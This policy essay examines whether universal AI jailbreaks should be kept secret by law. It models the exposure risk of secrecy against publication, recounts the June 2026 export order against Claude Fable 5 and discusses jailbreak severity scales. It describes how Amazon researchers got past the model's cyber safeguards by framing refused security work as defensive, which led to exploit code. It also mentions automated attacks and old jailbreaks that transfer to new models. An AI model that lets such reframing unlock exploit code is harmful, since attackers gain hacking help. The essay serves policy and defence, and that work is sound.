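Nuclear secrecy could work partly because its secrets kept their value for decades and few people could produce new ones. A jailbreak loses its value when the developer changes the safeguards or attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

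Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak can lose value over time. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been severe. Finding it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

Open-weight models shorten this period further because their users need no jailbreak. In 2025 these models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI warns that open models may not match the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But if the earlier pattern holds, the hacking abilities that a jailbreak unlocks in today's best models will be available to everyone in a downloadable model in perhaps a year.

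A developer can often repair the model much sooner than that. When the government objected to one reported bypass of Fable 5 on June 12, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and by June 30 the classifier was blocking that technique over 99% of the time. But it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Some jailbreaks take longer to fix. Anthropic considers software flaws generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and its rating scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Google is more pessimistic, saying that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to defences that block whole classes of jailbreaks. Both sides may be right about different jailbreaks. A jailbreak that lasts for months would be the best candidate for secrecy, although attackers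 would also have months to find it.

One developer's fix does not protect another developer's model. 0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, ran its whole collection against Fable 5 on launch day and reports that eleven old ones worked with no new research. The company sells security products, and its count does not measure how serious the eleven were. Still, the result is evidence that a technique can keep working on models released after the one it was first used on. A jailbreak that transfers between models is the closest equivalent to a bomb design, which works for any country with the materials.

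A jailbreak string is easy to test, but people still disagree about what a successful test proves. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. Anyone deciding whether to obey a secrecy law would face the same disagreement, and would know less than the developer about what the model can do.

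Foreign discoverers make secrecy harder for jailbreaks than they did for the early nuclear programme. AISI, which found the GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 jailbreaks, is part of the British government and would not be bound by an American statute. It published its automated attack method. The wider form of restriction at birth, which covers techniques as well as jailbreak strings, could have stopped an American laboratory from publishing the same method, but the laboratory could still have read the British paper.

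### Who can use what is published

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of the kinds he describes fit jailbreaks well. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ or, in this case, a jailbreak string. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop, such as a jailbreak technique. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts is worth pursuing.

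A publication can do harm by drawing attention to information, even when every part of it was already public. This is an attention hazard, and it might matter for jailbreaks because FAR.AI made its own from public techniques, and the skill lay in choosing and combining them. But Bostrom allows that near-absolute freedom of inquiry may still be the best policy, because exceptions made for convenience could weaken the habit of telling the truth.

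Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) took up the practical question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They warned AI researchers against borrowing the software industry's belief that disclosure usually helps defenders. Whether it does, they argued, depends on several things:

- whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway;
- how well each side can understand and apply it;
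- how much effort defenders will put into finding a solution;
- whether a good solution exists;
- how easily that solution can spread to everyone who needs it.

A software flaw does well on this test because the developer can write a patch, but many harmful uses of AI do badly. For example, if research makes it easier to deceive people, no patch can make them less susceptible.

A universal jailbreak falls between these cases. A fix can spread more easily than an ordinary software patch, because the developer of a closed model can update it for every user at once, while companies may leave a patch uninstalled for months. Only the developer can apply the fix, though. A hospital that reads about a flaw in software it runs can switch off the affected system, but it can do nothing to the model when it reads a jailbreak string. Publication therefore gives the string to many possible attackers and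 only a handful of defenders, whom the finder could have told privately.

The case for telling developers first is strong, and Anthropic's account of its work with AISI and the American testing centre, CAISI, supports it. Government testers found universal jailbreaks of the company's safeguards and reported them privately, and the company used them to improve its filters without anyone having to reveal the details to attackers.

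One reply is that the handful of defenders may not act. A developer that ignores private reports might fix the model quickly once its customers can read about the problem. Publication also reaches affected developers the finder didn't know about, and researchers who might invent a better defence. Anthropic, in presenting its severity scale, repeats the security community's long-held view that responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Responsible disclosure normally means waiting for a fix, so this view supports publishing after an embargo much better than it supports posting a working jailbreak the day it is found.

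Shevlane and Dafoe's warning also needs adjusting for the kind of harm a jailbreak enables. A developer can block the string but cannot recall instructions the model has already given. If an attacker can extract everything needed for a biological weapon in an afternoon, a fix that arrives a week later comes too late to stop that attacker. But if a cyberattack needs the model's help at every step, blocking the string may stop it partway through.

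### A worked example

How these considerations balance depends mainly on how fast attackers find the jailbreak and how fast the developer fixes it. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and tells only the developer, who takes *T* weeks to block it. Attackers independently find it, or one just as good, at a steady rate of *r* per week. The chance that they have it after *t* weeks is then 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding up that chance over the whole *T* weeks gives the expected exposure, meaning the average time for which attackers hold a working jailbreak:

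exposure under secrecy = *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

Let *r* be 0.1, so that attackers have just under a 10% chance of finding the jailbreak in the first week. If the fix takes one week, the expected exposure is 0.05 weeks, or about eight hours. If it takes eight weeks, the expected exposure is 2.5 weeks. Making the delay eight times longer increases the exposure about fifty times, because a slow fix gives attackers more time both to find the jailbreak and to use it.

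Suppose the researcher publishes at once and embarrasses the developer into fixing the jailbreak within a week. The exposure is then one week, because attackers have the jailbreak the whole time. Publication is much worse than secrecy if the developer would have taken a week anyway, and better if the developer would have taken eight. The two policies break even when the private fix would take just under five weeks.

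But publication also increases the number of attackers. If it doubles them, the week of exposure counts as two, which is still less than the 2.5 for an eight-week private fix. With these numbers, publication is safer only if it multiplies the attackers by less than 2.5, and a working string posted on a popular site could easily exceed that. If it multiplied them by ten, the developer would have to take over 18 weeks to fix a private report before publication became safer.

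Nobody knows the value of *r*, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows the exposure under secrecy for the two rates found in the 2017 software studies, converted to weekly rates, and for two faster ones.

| Rediscovery rate per week | One-week fix | Eight-week fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (secretly held exploits) | under 0.01 weeks | 0.04 weeks |
| 0.017 (Android flaws) | 0.01 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
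| 0.1 | 0.05 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 1 | 0.4 weeks | 7 weeks |

At either software rate, secrecy is better than publication even if the developer takes eight weeks and publication attracts no new attackers. At a rate of one a week, secrecy achieves little if the developer is slow, and publication is better unless it increases the number of attackers at least sevenfold. AISI took six hours with GPT-5.5, which suggests that an expert team can at least match that rate against some models. Most criminals are not an expert team, but only one of them needs to succeed and share the result.

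This calculation leaves out several things that could change the comparison between secrecy and publication. Attackers may already have the jailbreak when the researcher finds it. If there is a one-in-five chance that they do, the exposure for the eight-week fix rises from 2.5 weeks to 3.6. Attackers also differ in how much damage they can do, so many novices who learn the jailbreak from publication may do less harm than one skilled group. And publication may not produce a fix in a week if the jailbreak exploits something the AI model needs for ordinary work. In that case, publication exposes the AI model to more attackers for as long as the repair takes.

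The comparison also covers only the time before the fix. Once a developer has blocked the jailbreak, that model's exposure is close to zero whether or not the string is secret, so the formula doesn't justify the indefinite secrecy that restricting jailbreaks from the moment they are found would impose. The best remaining reason for that secrecy is that the same string may work on another company's model. If it does, *T* is still running there, and it may run for a long time if nobody is allowed to tell that company.

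## The June 2026 export order over a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

The June 2026 export order restricted Claude Fable 5 rather than the jailbreak. It led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Officials did not publish the evidence behind the order.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations for cyber defence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

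Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. They took security work that the model had refused to do and presented it as routine defensive work. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon, which GeekWire reports had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, promptly told the company what it had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter, according to Fortune (2026).

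The two sides describe the next day differently in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions.

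The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either version, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

Negotiations began almost at once. On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

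### How the order worked in law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what American companies need a licence to send abroad. Companies can usually find the rules in published lists, but the bureau can also send an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

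Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. S&P Global (2026) reports that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, do not need to approve such letters.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to France.

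Lutnick cited two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second basis is odd for a ban that also covered Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

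### Whether using a model remotely is an export

A Fable 5 user sends text to Anthropic's service and receives text back, but never gets the model's parameters or source code. The order is lawful as a deemed export only if that exchange counts as a "release" of the model's technology, which is a stretch according to the Harvard essay.

The bureau's record supports that view. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

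The government could answer that remote use can give away the model's abilities. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. If that possibility does not make releasing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make remote use of a model one.

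Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools. This is closer to what worried officials. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers. A ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so on this theory the order's legality depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

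On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority, and it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its law firm's July 31 notice, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As in the *Progressive* case, the government withdrew its restriction before the courts had settled whether it was lawful.

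### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, in a post that Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* and expanded it when the model returned. Katie Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She published her view in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, through Luta Security, the security company she founded. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter to Lutnick that about 100 security professionals had signed by June 15, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune.

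| Account | How serious the jailbreak was | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | It got past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Anthropic should fix the flaw or withdraw the model, which it had refused to do |
| Anthropic | It was narrow and turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find | The government should block models only through a fair and transparent process set by statute |
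| Moussouris | It was ordinary defensive work and not a real bypass | The government should lift the order, and nobody should try to remove the ability |
| Open letter | Fable 5 gave no unique help, because other models already found flaws and wrote working exploits | The government should lift the order |

Officials gave several reasons for the order, which implied different conditions for lifting it. Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch the jailbreak. Another official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign military intelligence. A patch would have satisfied Sacks without making the government's systems any safer.

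Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the answers in the report gave an attacker almost no uplift, because weaker models could have provided them.

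However, the tests provide less evidence of what a more determined user could have done with the same technique. According to Moussouris's description of the report, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Mythos 5 is dangerous mainly because it can find serious flaws that nobody knows about and combine them into an attack. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of those abilities, but outsiders could not test that conclusion while the report was private and the model was offline.

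Anthropic's first statement also omitted the exploit code, which the company did not mention until June 30. The statement described the jailbreak as a way of finding and fixing minor flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on the ability to produce exploit code, according to people familiar with them. Security teams write such code to confirm that a flaw is real, but criminals can use it as a starting point.

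CAISI examined both the original and improved safeguards, and its researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict. That verdict is in some tension with Kessler's testimony. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still have a gap.

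Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The results of Anthropic's new classifier suggest she was wrong about the fix, at least for the technique in the report, but right about the harm to ordinary coding work. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that this leaves defenders with a weaker model. Attackers may not be much worse off, since Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them.

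The signers of the open letter knew a great deal about what other models could do, but most had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The letter is good evidence that security teams valued Fable 5, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak.

### What the order left unrestricted

The order did not forbid Amazon, Moussouris or anyone else from describing the jailbreak. Within three days, Moussouris had published an outline of it, which news outlets repeated. By then, nobody could try the technique on Fable 5 because Anthropic had switched the model off.

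For a short time this gave better protection than secrecy could, because it worked against attackers who already had the jailbreak, had found a different one or lived abroad. It also took the model away from people with good reasons to use it, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had been testing it.

A rule restricting universal jailbreaks from the moment they are found might not have covered this one, which Anthropic called narrow. It might have counted as universal if Sacks was right that it opened up the abilities of Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers would have had to decide for themselves whether it qualified before they knew whom they could lawfully tell.

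Amazon's report stayed unpublished, although no law required it to be kept secret. On June 19 the hosts of the security podcast Three Buddy Problem asked why in *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess* (2026). People who wanted to judge the order had to rely either on officials who showed no evidence or on Anthropic and a reviewer it had chosen. Even in the *Progressive* case, defence lawyers with security clearances could read the government's secret affidavits and answer them before a judge. Anthropic, by contrast, said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

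Members of Congress were no better informed. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for the tests behind the order and for evidence that the dangerous ability was unique to Anthropic's models, and requested an answer by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In August, five senators were still asking how officials would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks" from unacceptable risks (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

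A law restricting jailbreaks would make such claims harder to check. If the law had covered Amazon's report, Anthropic would have needed official permission to show it to Moussouris. The government could then have controlled both the accusation and the evidence for rebutting it.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Officials had good reasons to take the claim seriously on June 12. It came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little to gain from exaggerating a flaw in the company's new product. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too dangerous to release publicly without strong safeguards, and British testers had already bypassed some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours.

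If the jailbreak had given access to everything Mythos 5 could do, each day of investigation would have given attackers another day to use it. Officials can lift an order in an afternoon, but they cannot undo a break-in at a bank or a power company. Judge Warren relied on a similar comparison when he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing. The comparison is more persuasive here because the order interrupted a service and left people free to speak about the flaw.

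But this reasoning supports a pause of a few days much better than one of eighteen. Officials could have quickly done the most useful check, which was to give the same tasks to weaker models. Anthropic reported on the day of the order that GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities. If that was correct, shutting down Fable 5 removed very little danger. Withholding the details from Anthropic didn't help either, since the company already had Amazon's findings and was the only one that could repair the model.

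The shutdown also created security problems. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group that helped draft the open letter, points out that many developers of open-source software are not American citizens and use AI to repair flaws before criminals exploit them. The five senators feared that customers would come to see Chinese models as more dependable and switch to them. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order, although a single share price is weak evidence of a lasting shift.

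Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release anything. That is probably true, but officials never announced that standard or any other, so other developers could not tell what might get their own models withdrawn.

The order may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon told Anthropic first, as security researchers generally recommend, and a few days later the product was offline worldwide. Another company that finds a flaw in a partner's model might now report it more quietly, or not look for flaws at all, though we can't tell from one case how often that will happen.

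### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports. Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It undertook to:

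- give officials early access to models that bring major advances relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before release;
- notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

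It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with other companies and opened a new programme for reporting them.

The promise to report jailbreaks gives officials some of the early warning that a secrecy law might provide, without making it a crime to know about them. But it covers only jailbreaks that Anthropic hears about, and it doesn't bind finders who tell nobody or who attack another company's model.

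Anthropic made these commitments under pressure, and other companies noticed. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's June executive order. By September Lutnick was saying that the administration trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

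## Which jailbreaks would be restricted

The fourth premise is that a statute can define the category. A universal jailbreak string need not be about anything dangerous, so the obvious way to define the category is by the severity of the string's effects. After the dispute over Fable 5, CNAS published a scheme for grading severity on June 26, 2026, and Anthropic outlined another on June 30.

### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

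Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and the company intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on;
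- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use the jailbreak is.

Graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because one of the model's answers is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because it combines with other open flaws. Anthropic does not treat this list as complete. This rule suits a company deciding which report to work on first, since overrating a jailbreak only wastes some engineers' time. In a criminal statute, a finder could work out the score correctly and still be wrong about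 the level, because an official had raised it for an unannounced reason.

CNAS also uses four axes: universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). It gives no scores and no formula for combining the axes, but its scheme applies to any subject, while Anthropic's covers only hacking. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would therefore have no CJS level.

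Both schemes grade a jailbreak partly on how widely it has spread, which is a problem for a secrecy law. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, and one that is already public gets the maximum score. A jailbreak's grade would therefore rise as secrecy became less useful. A statute could avoid this by ignoring discoverability or by grading every jailbreak as if it were already public.

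Neither scheme has become a settled standard. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft. No agency appears to have adopted CNAS's axes. The main development since the summer is a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's axes. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the proposal on November 10.

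The software industry's experience suggests caution about writing any such scale into law, because a score too crude to set repair deadlines is probably too crude to define a crime. Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article from the summer of 2026, reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal agencies' repair deadlines. The scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system.

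Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It would rather build on a scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, though the article's author helped found that project. The concern would be more serious if a statute used the scale, because a company that controlled the scale could change what counted as a crime by editing it.

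### How Log4Shell goes from severe to harmless

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that lets a model find the flaw is severe in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 today, because its capability gain has fallen to zero.

The model did essentially the same thing each time, and only the other available tools had changed. Grading this way is sensible for a company setting priorities, but under a statute, a string could leave the restricted category without anyone editing it, repairing the model or making an official decision. It would become legal to publish as soon as some other tool could provide the same help, and the finder might have no way of knowing that this had happened. If a rival company released a stronger model with weaker safeguards, many strings could become legal at once.

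A jailbreak can also become more severe after it is found. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in a model that can operate a company's live systems. A string that was harmless in March could therefore become dangerous in April because a business had connected the model to its servers, and the person who found the string might never hear about the change.

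### What a finder knows at the start

Restriction at birth would apply as soon as a jailbreak is found, but no one can grade the jailbreak until it has been tested. At first, the finder may have seen the model answer only one question it was supposed to refuse. To grade the jailbreak, they would need to try it on many other dangerous requests, judge whether the answers were correct, and give the same tasks to other models and tools. Anthropic rates the capability gain lower when many answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, so the finder might need to be such an expert. An ordinary user could not do this testing, and a specialist who did it would end up with a collection of dangerous answers, which is the harm the law is meant to prevent.

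Even well-equipped organizations need time to assess a jailbreak. Anthropic, the government and other partners spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report. Anthropic has promised to begin emergency measures against the most severe jailbreaks "upon confirmation of severity", so it expects to check before acting. Professionals also disagree about the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers "contest severity" even when the report comes from FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release.

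A supporter of the rule could answer that the finder does not need to know the grade immediately. The law would forbid passing the string on, so anyone in doubt could keep quiet until they found out. That is reasonable for a researcher who can postpone a paper. It works less well for a user who sends a strange conversation to a colleague to ask why the model answered, because they need to show it to someone to find out what they have, and doing so may be an offence.

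### Seven hard cases

A broad rule might restrict any string that gets a model past its safeguards on many prohibited requests, along with any description of a technique that would let a reader write such a string. A narrow rule might restrict only the string, and only while it is unpublished and gets a publicly available model to give seriously harmful help that people cannot get elsewhere.

| Case | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
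|---|---|---|
| A string that worked until yesterday's fix | Restricted until an official releases it | Free |
| A string that unlocks only crude language | Restricted if the developer prohibits such language | Free |
| A string that works on an open-weight model alone | Restricted | Free |
| A string produced by an AI system | Restricted as soon as the system produces it | Restricted if it is severe enough |
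| A technique described without its string | Restricted if a reader could write a working string from it | Free |
| A string already posted online | Restricted, so reposting it is an offence | Free |
| A string found by accident by an ordinary user | Restricted | Restricted if it is severe enough |

The narrow rule needs to define when a string counts as "fixed". Anthropic expects the few attempts that get past its new classifier to produce answers too vague to help an attacker. But suppose a fix for a more dangerous string blocked 99% of attempts and the rest got full answers. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might notice and ban the account first, but a statute would still have to specify how often a fix must work. It would also have to specify what happens if the string still works on another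 company's model.

Whether the broad rule covers a jailbreak that makes a model swear depends on what the developer prohibits. If one company bans swearing and another allows it, the same string is restricted for the first company's model but not for the second's. A company could also create new restricted information by tightening its terms of use. Under Anthropic's scale, a string that only produces swearing would be CJS-0 because it gives an attacker nothing. Anthropic also leaves out techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The company already publishes those instructions. A workable statute would have to list the harms that matter, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, instead of relying on company policy.

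**The open-weight model.** Users of a downloadable model hardly need a jailbreak, but it is hard to show that a string works only on such a model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems. To be sure that the narrow rule didn't apply, a finder would therefore have to try the string on the leading closed models, and might find that it works on them too and is restricted.

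An automated search can generate jailbreak strings faster than anyone can read them, so under the broad rule a laboratory would hold restricted information before any person knew it existed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be broken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. A weakly guarded model can have hundreds of universal jailbreaks, so one inexpensive project could create hundreds of restricted items.

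Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, draws on 8.5 million conversations in which people or programs attacked models. If only one in 10,000 had produced a universal jailbreak, the company would hold 850. Some of the attacks come from public competitions, and under the broad rule a contestant might break the law by submitting a winning entry. The burden would also be heaviest for models that are easy to break, where secrecy helps least.

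The narrow rule's clear boundary makes it easier to obey, but also easy to evade. A finder could describe the technique precisely and leave the last few lines for the reader or an AI system to write. Turning a technique into a working string also takes less effort as automated attackers improve. If the rule covers only exact text, changing one word creates an unrestricted string that may work just as well. Congress could extend the rule to "substantially similar" strings, but it would then have to define similarity. That would often mean asking whether two strings use the same technique, which brings back the uncertainty of the broad rule.

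FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A ban on reposting it would not take it away from people who had already copied it. The ban might also stop a researcher from showing DeepSeek's customers that the company had left a known flaw open, although the researcher could still report that the flaw existed. But if every published jailbreak were exempt, a finder could post one anonymously on an obscure forum and then claim that it was public. The exemption should therefore cover only jailbreaks that are easy to find, and should not protect the person who first posted one unlawfully.

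**The accidental finder.** An ordinary user may find a jailbreak without realizing it. Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that the prompts in Amazon's report "worked because they were defensive requests". A programmer who asked Fable 5 for similar help with their own code could have bypassed the same safeguard by accident. Amazon's technique was probably too narrow for either rule to cover, but someone could stumble on a universal jailbreak in the same way. The narrow rule does not solve this problem, because it depends on how severe the jailbreak is, which the user cannot measure. Both rules would need to exempt people who had no good reason to think they had a jailbreak.

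### The narrowest workable category

These cases suggest a much smaller category than "universal jailbreaks". A string would be restricted only if all of the following were true:

1. Government testers have reproduced it and shown that it gets a publicly available model to provide severe uplift on many tasks in a field listed in the statute.
2. At least one affected developer has not yet fixed it, by a published standard.
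3. Neither the string nor an equally good jailbreak of the same model is easy to find in public.
4. The person holding it has received written notice of the restriction.
5. No more than, say, 60 days have passed since the notice, unless a new test shows that the first three conditions still hold.

This definition handles most of the hard cases. It excludes crude language, fixed strings and anything already in circulation, and someone who finds a jailbreak by accident has no duty until an official contacts them. The third condition also excludes models with so many known jailbreaks that hiding another would achieve nothing. The definition does not cover techniques, which is a real loss because they may last longer than strings.

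But this restriction begins only when an official has tested the string and notified its holder, which might be weeks after discovery. This arrangement resembles a patent secrecy order, though with a stricter test and a shorter duration. Congress could move the start back to discovery by making severity a question of fact for a court to decide later, instead of requiring an official finding. The finder would then have to guess the result of a test that nobody had yet run, and the law could be challenged as too vague to follow.

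The narrow category also applies to fewer people. It doesn't cover a finder who posts a jailbreak string before officials know about it, so it mostly affects people who have already chosen to report. Its main use would be against someone who reported a severe jailbreak but wanted to publish it before the fix was ready. That could matter a great deal in a particular case, but such cases are probably rare.

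### A broad rule for a few weeks

Supporters of a stricter rule could reply that restricting a jailbreak only after it is graded would often be too late, because a new jailbreak is most useful to attackers before the developer has repaired anything. Congress could instead briefly restrict every string that appears to be universal, starting when it is discovered. The finder would have to report it, and officials would then have perhaps 14 days to grade it. If they had not graded it severe by then, the finder could publish it.

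This would still restrict a jailbreak from the moment it is found, but only for a limited time. It would allow many small mistakes to avoid a few large ones, as Anthropic's safety margin does. Most researchers would lose little by waiting two weeks to publish. The finder's decision would also be easier, because they would only need to notice that the same text had worked on several plainly dangerous requests, not compare the model with every other tool.

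The reply is persuasive for a rule that covers only strings, only a short list of dangerous subjects and only models with strong safeguards, but it is much weaker for a rule that covers all universal jailbreaks. A team of testers that spent two weeks on each one, as Anthropic and its partners did with Amazon's report, would need almost four years to test a hundred. Testers could group similar strings and dismiss trivial ones quickly, but a single automated search could still produce more than they could handle.

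Deciding when the 14 days should start is also difficult. If the period began at discovery, a finder could hide the string for two weeks and then publish it, and officials could seldom prove the date of discovery. The period would have to begin when the finder reported the string, so someone who never reported it would remain under the restriction indefinitely. That is harsh on a person who didn't recognize what they had, though an exemption for honest ignorance would help.

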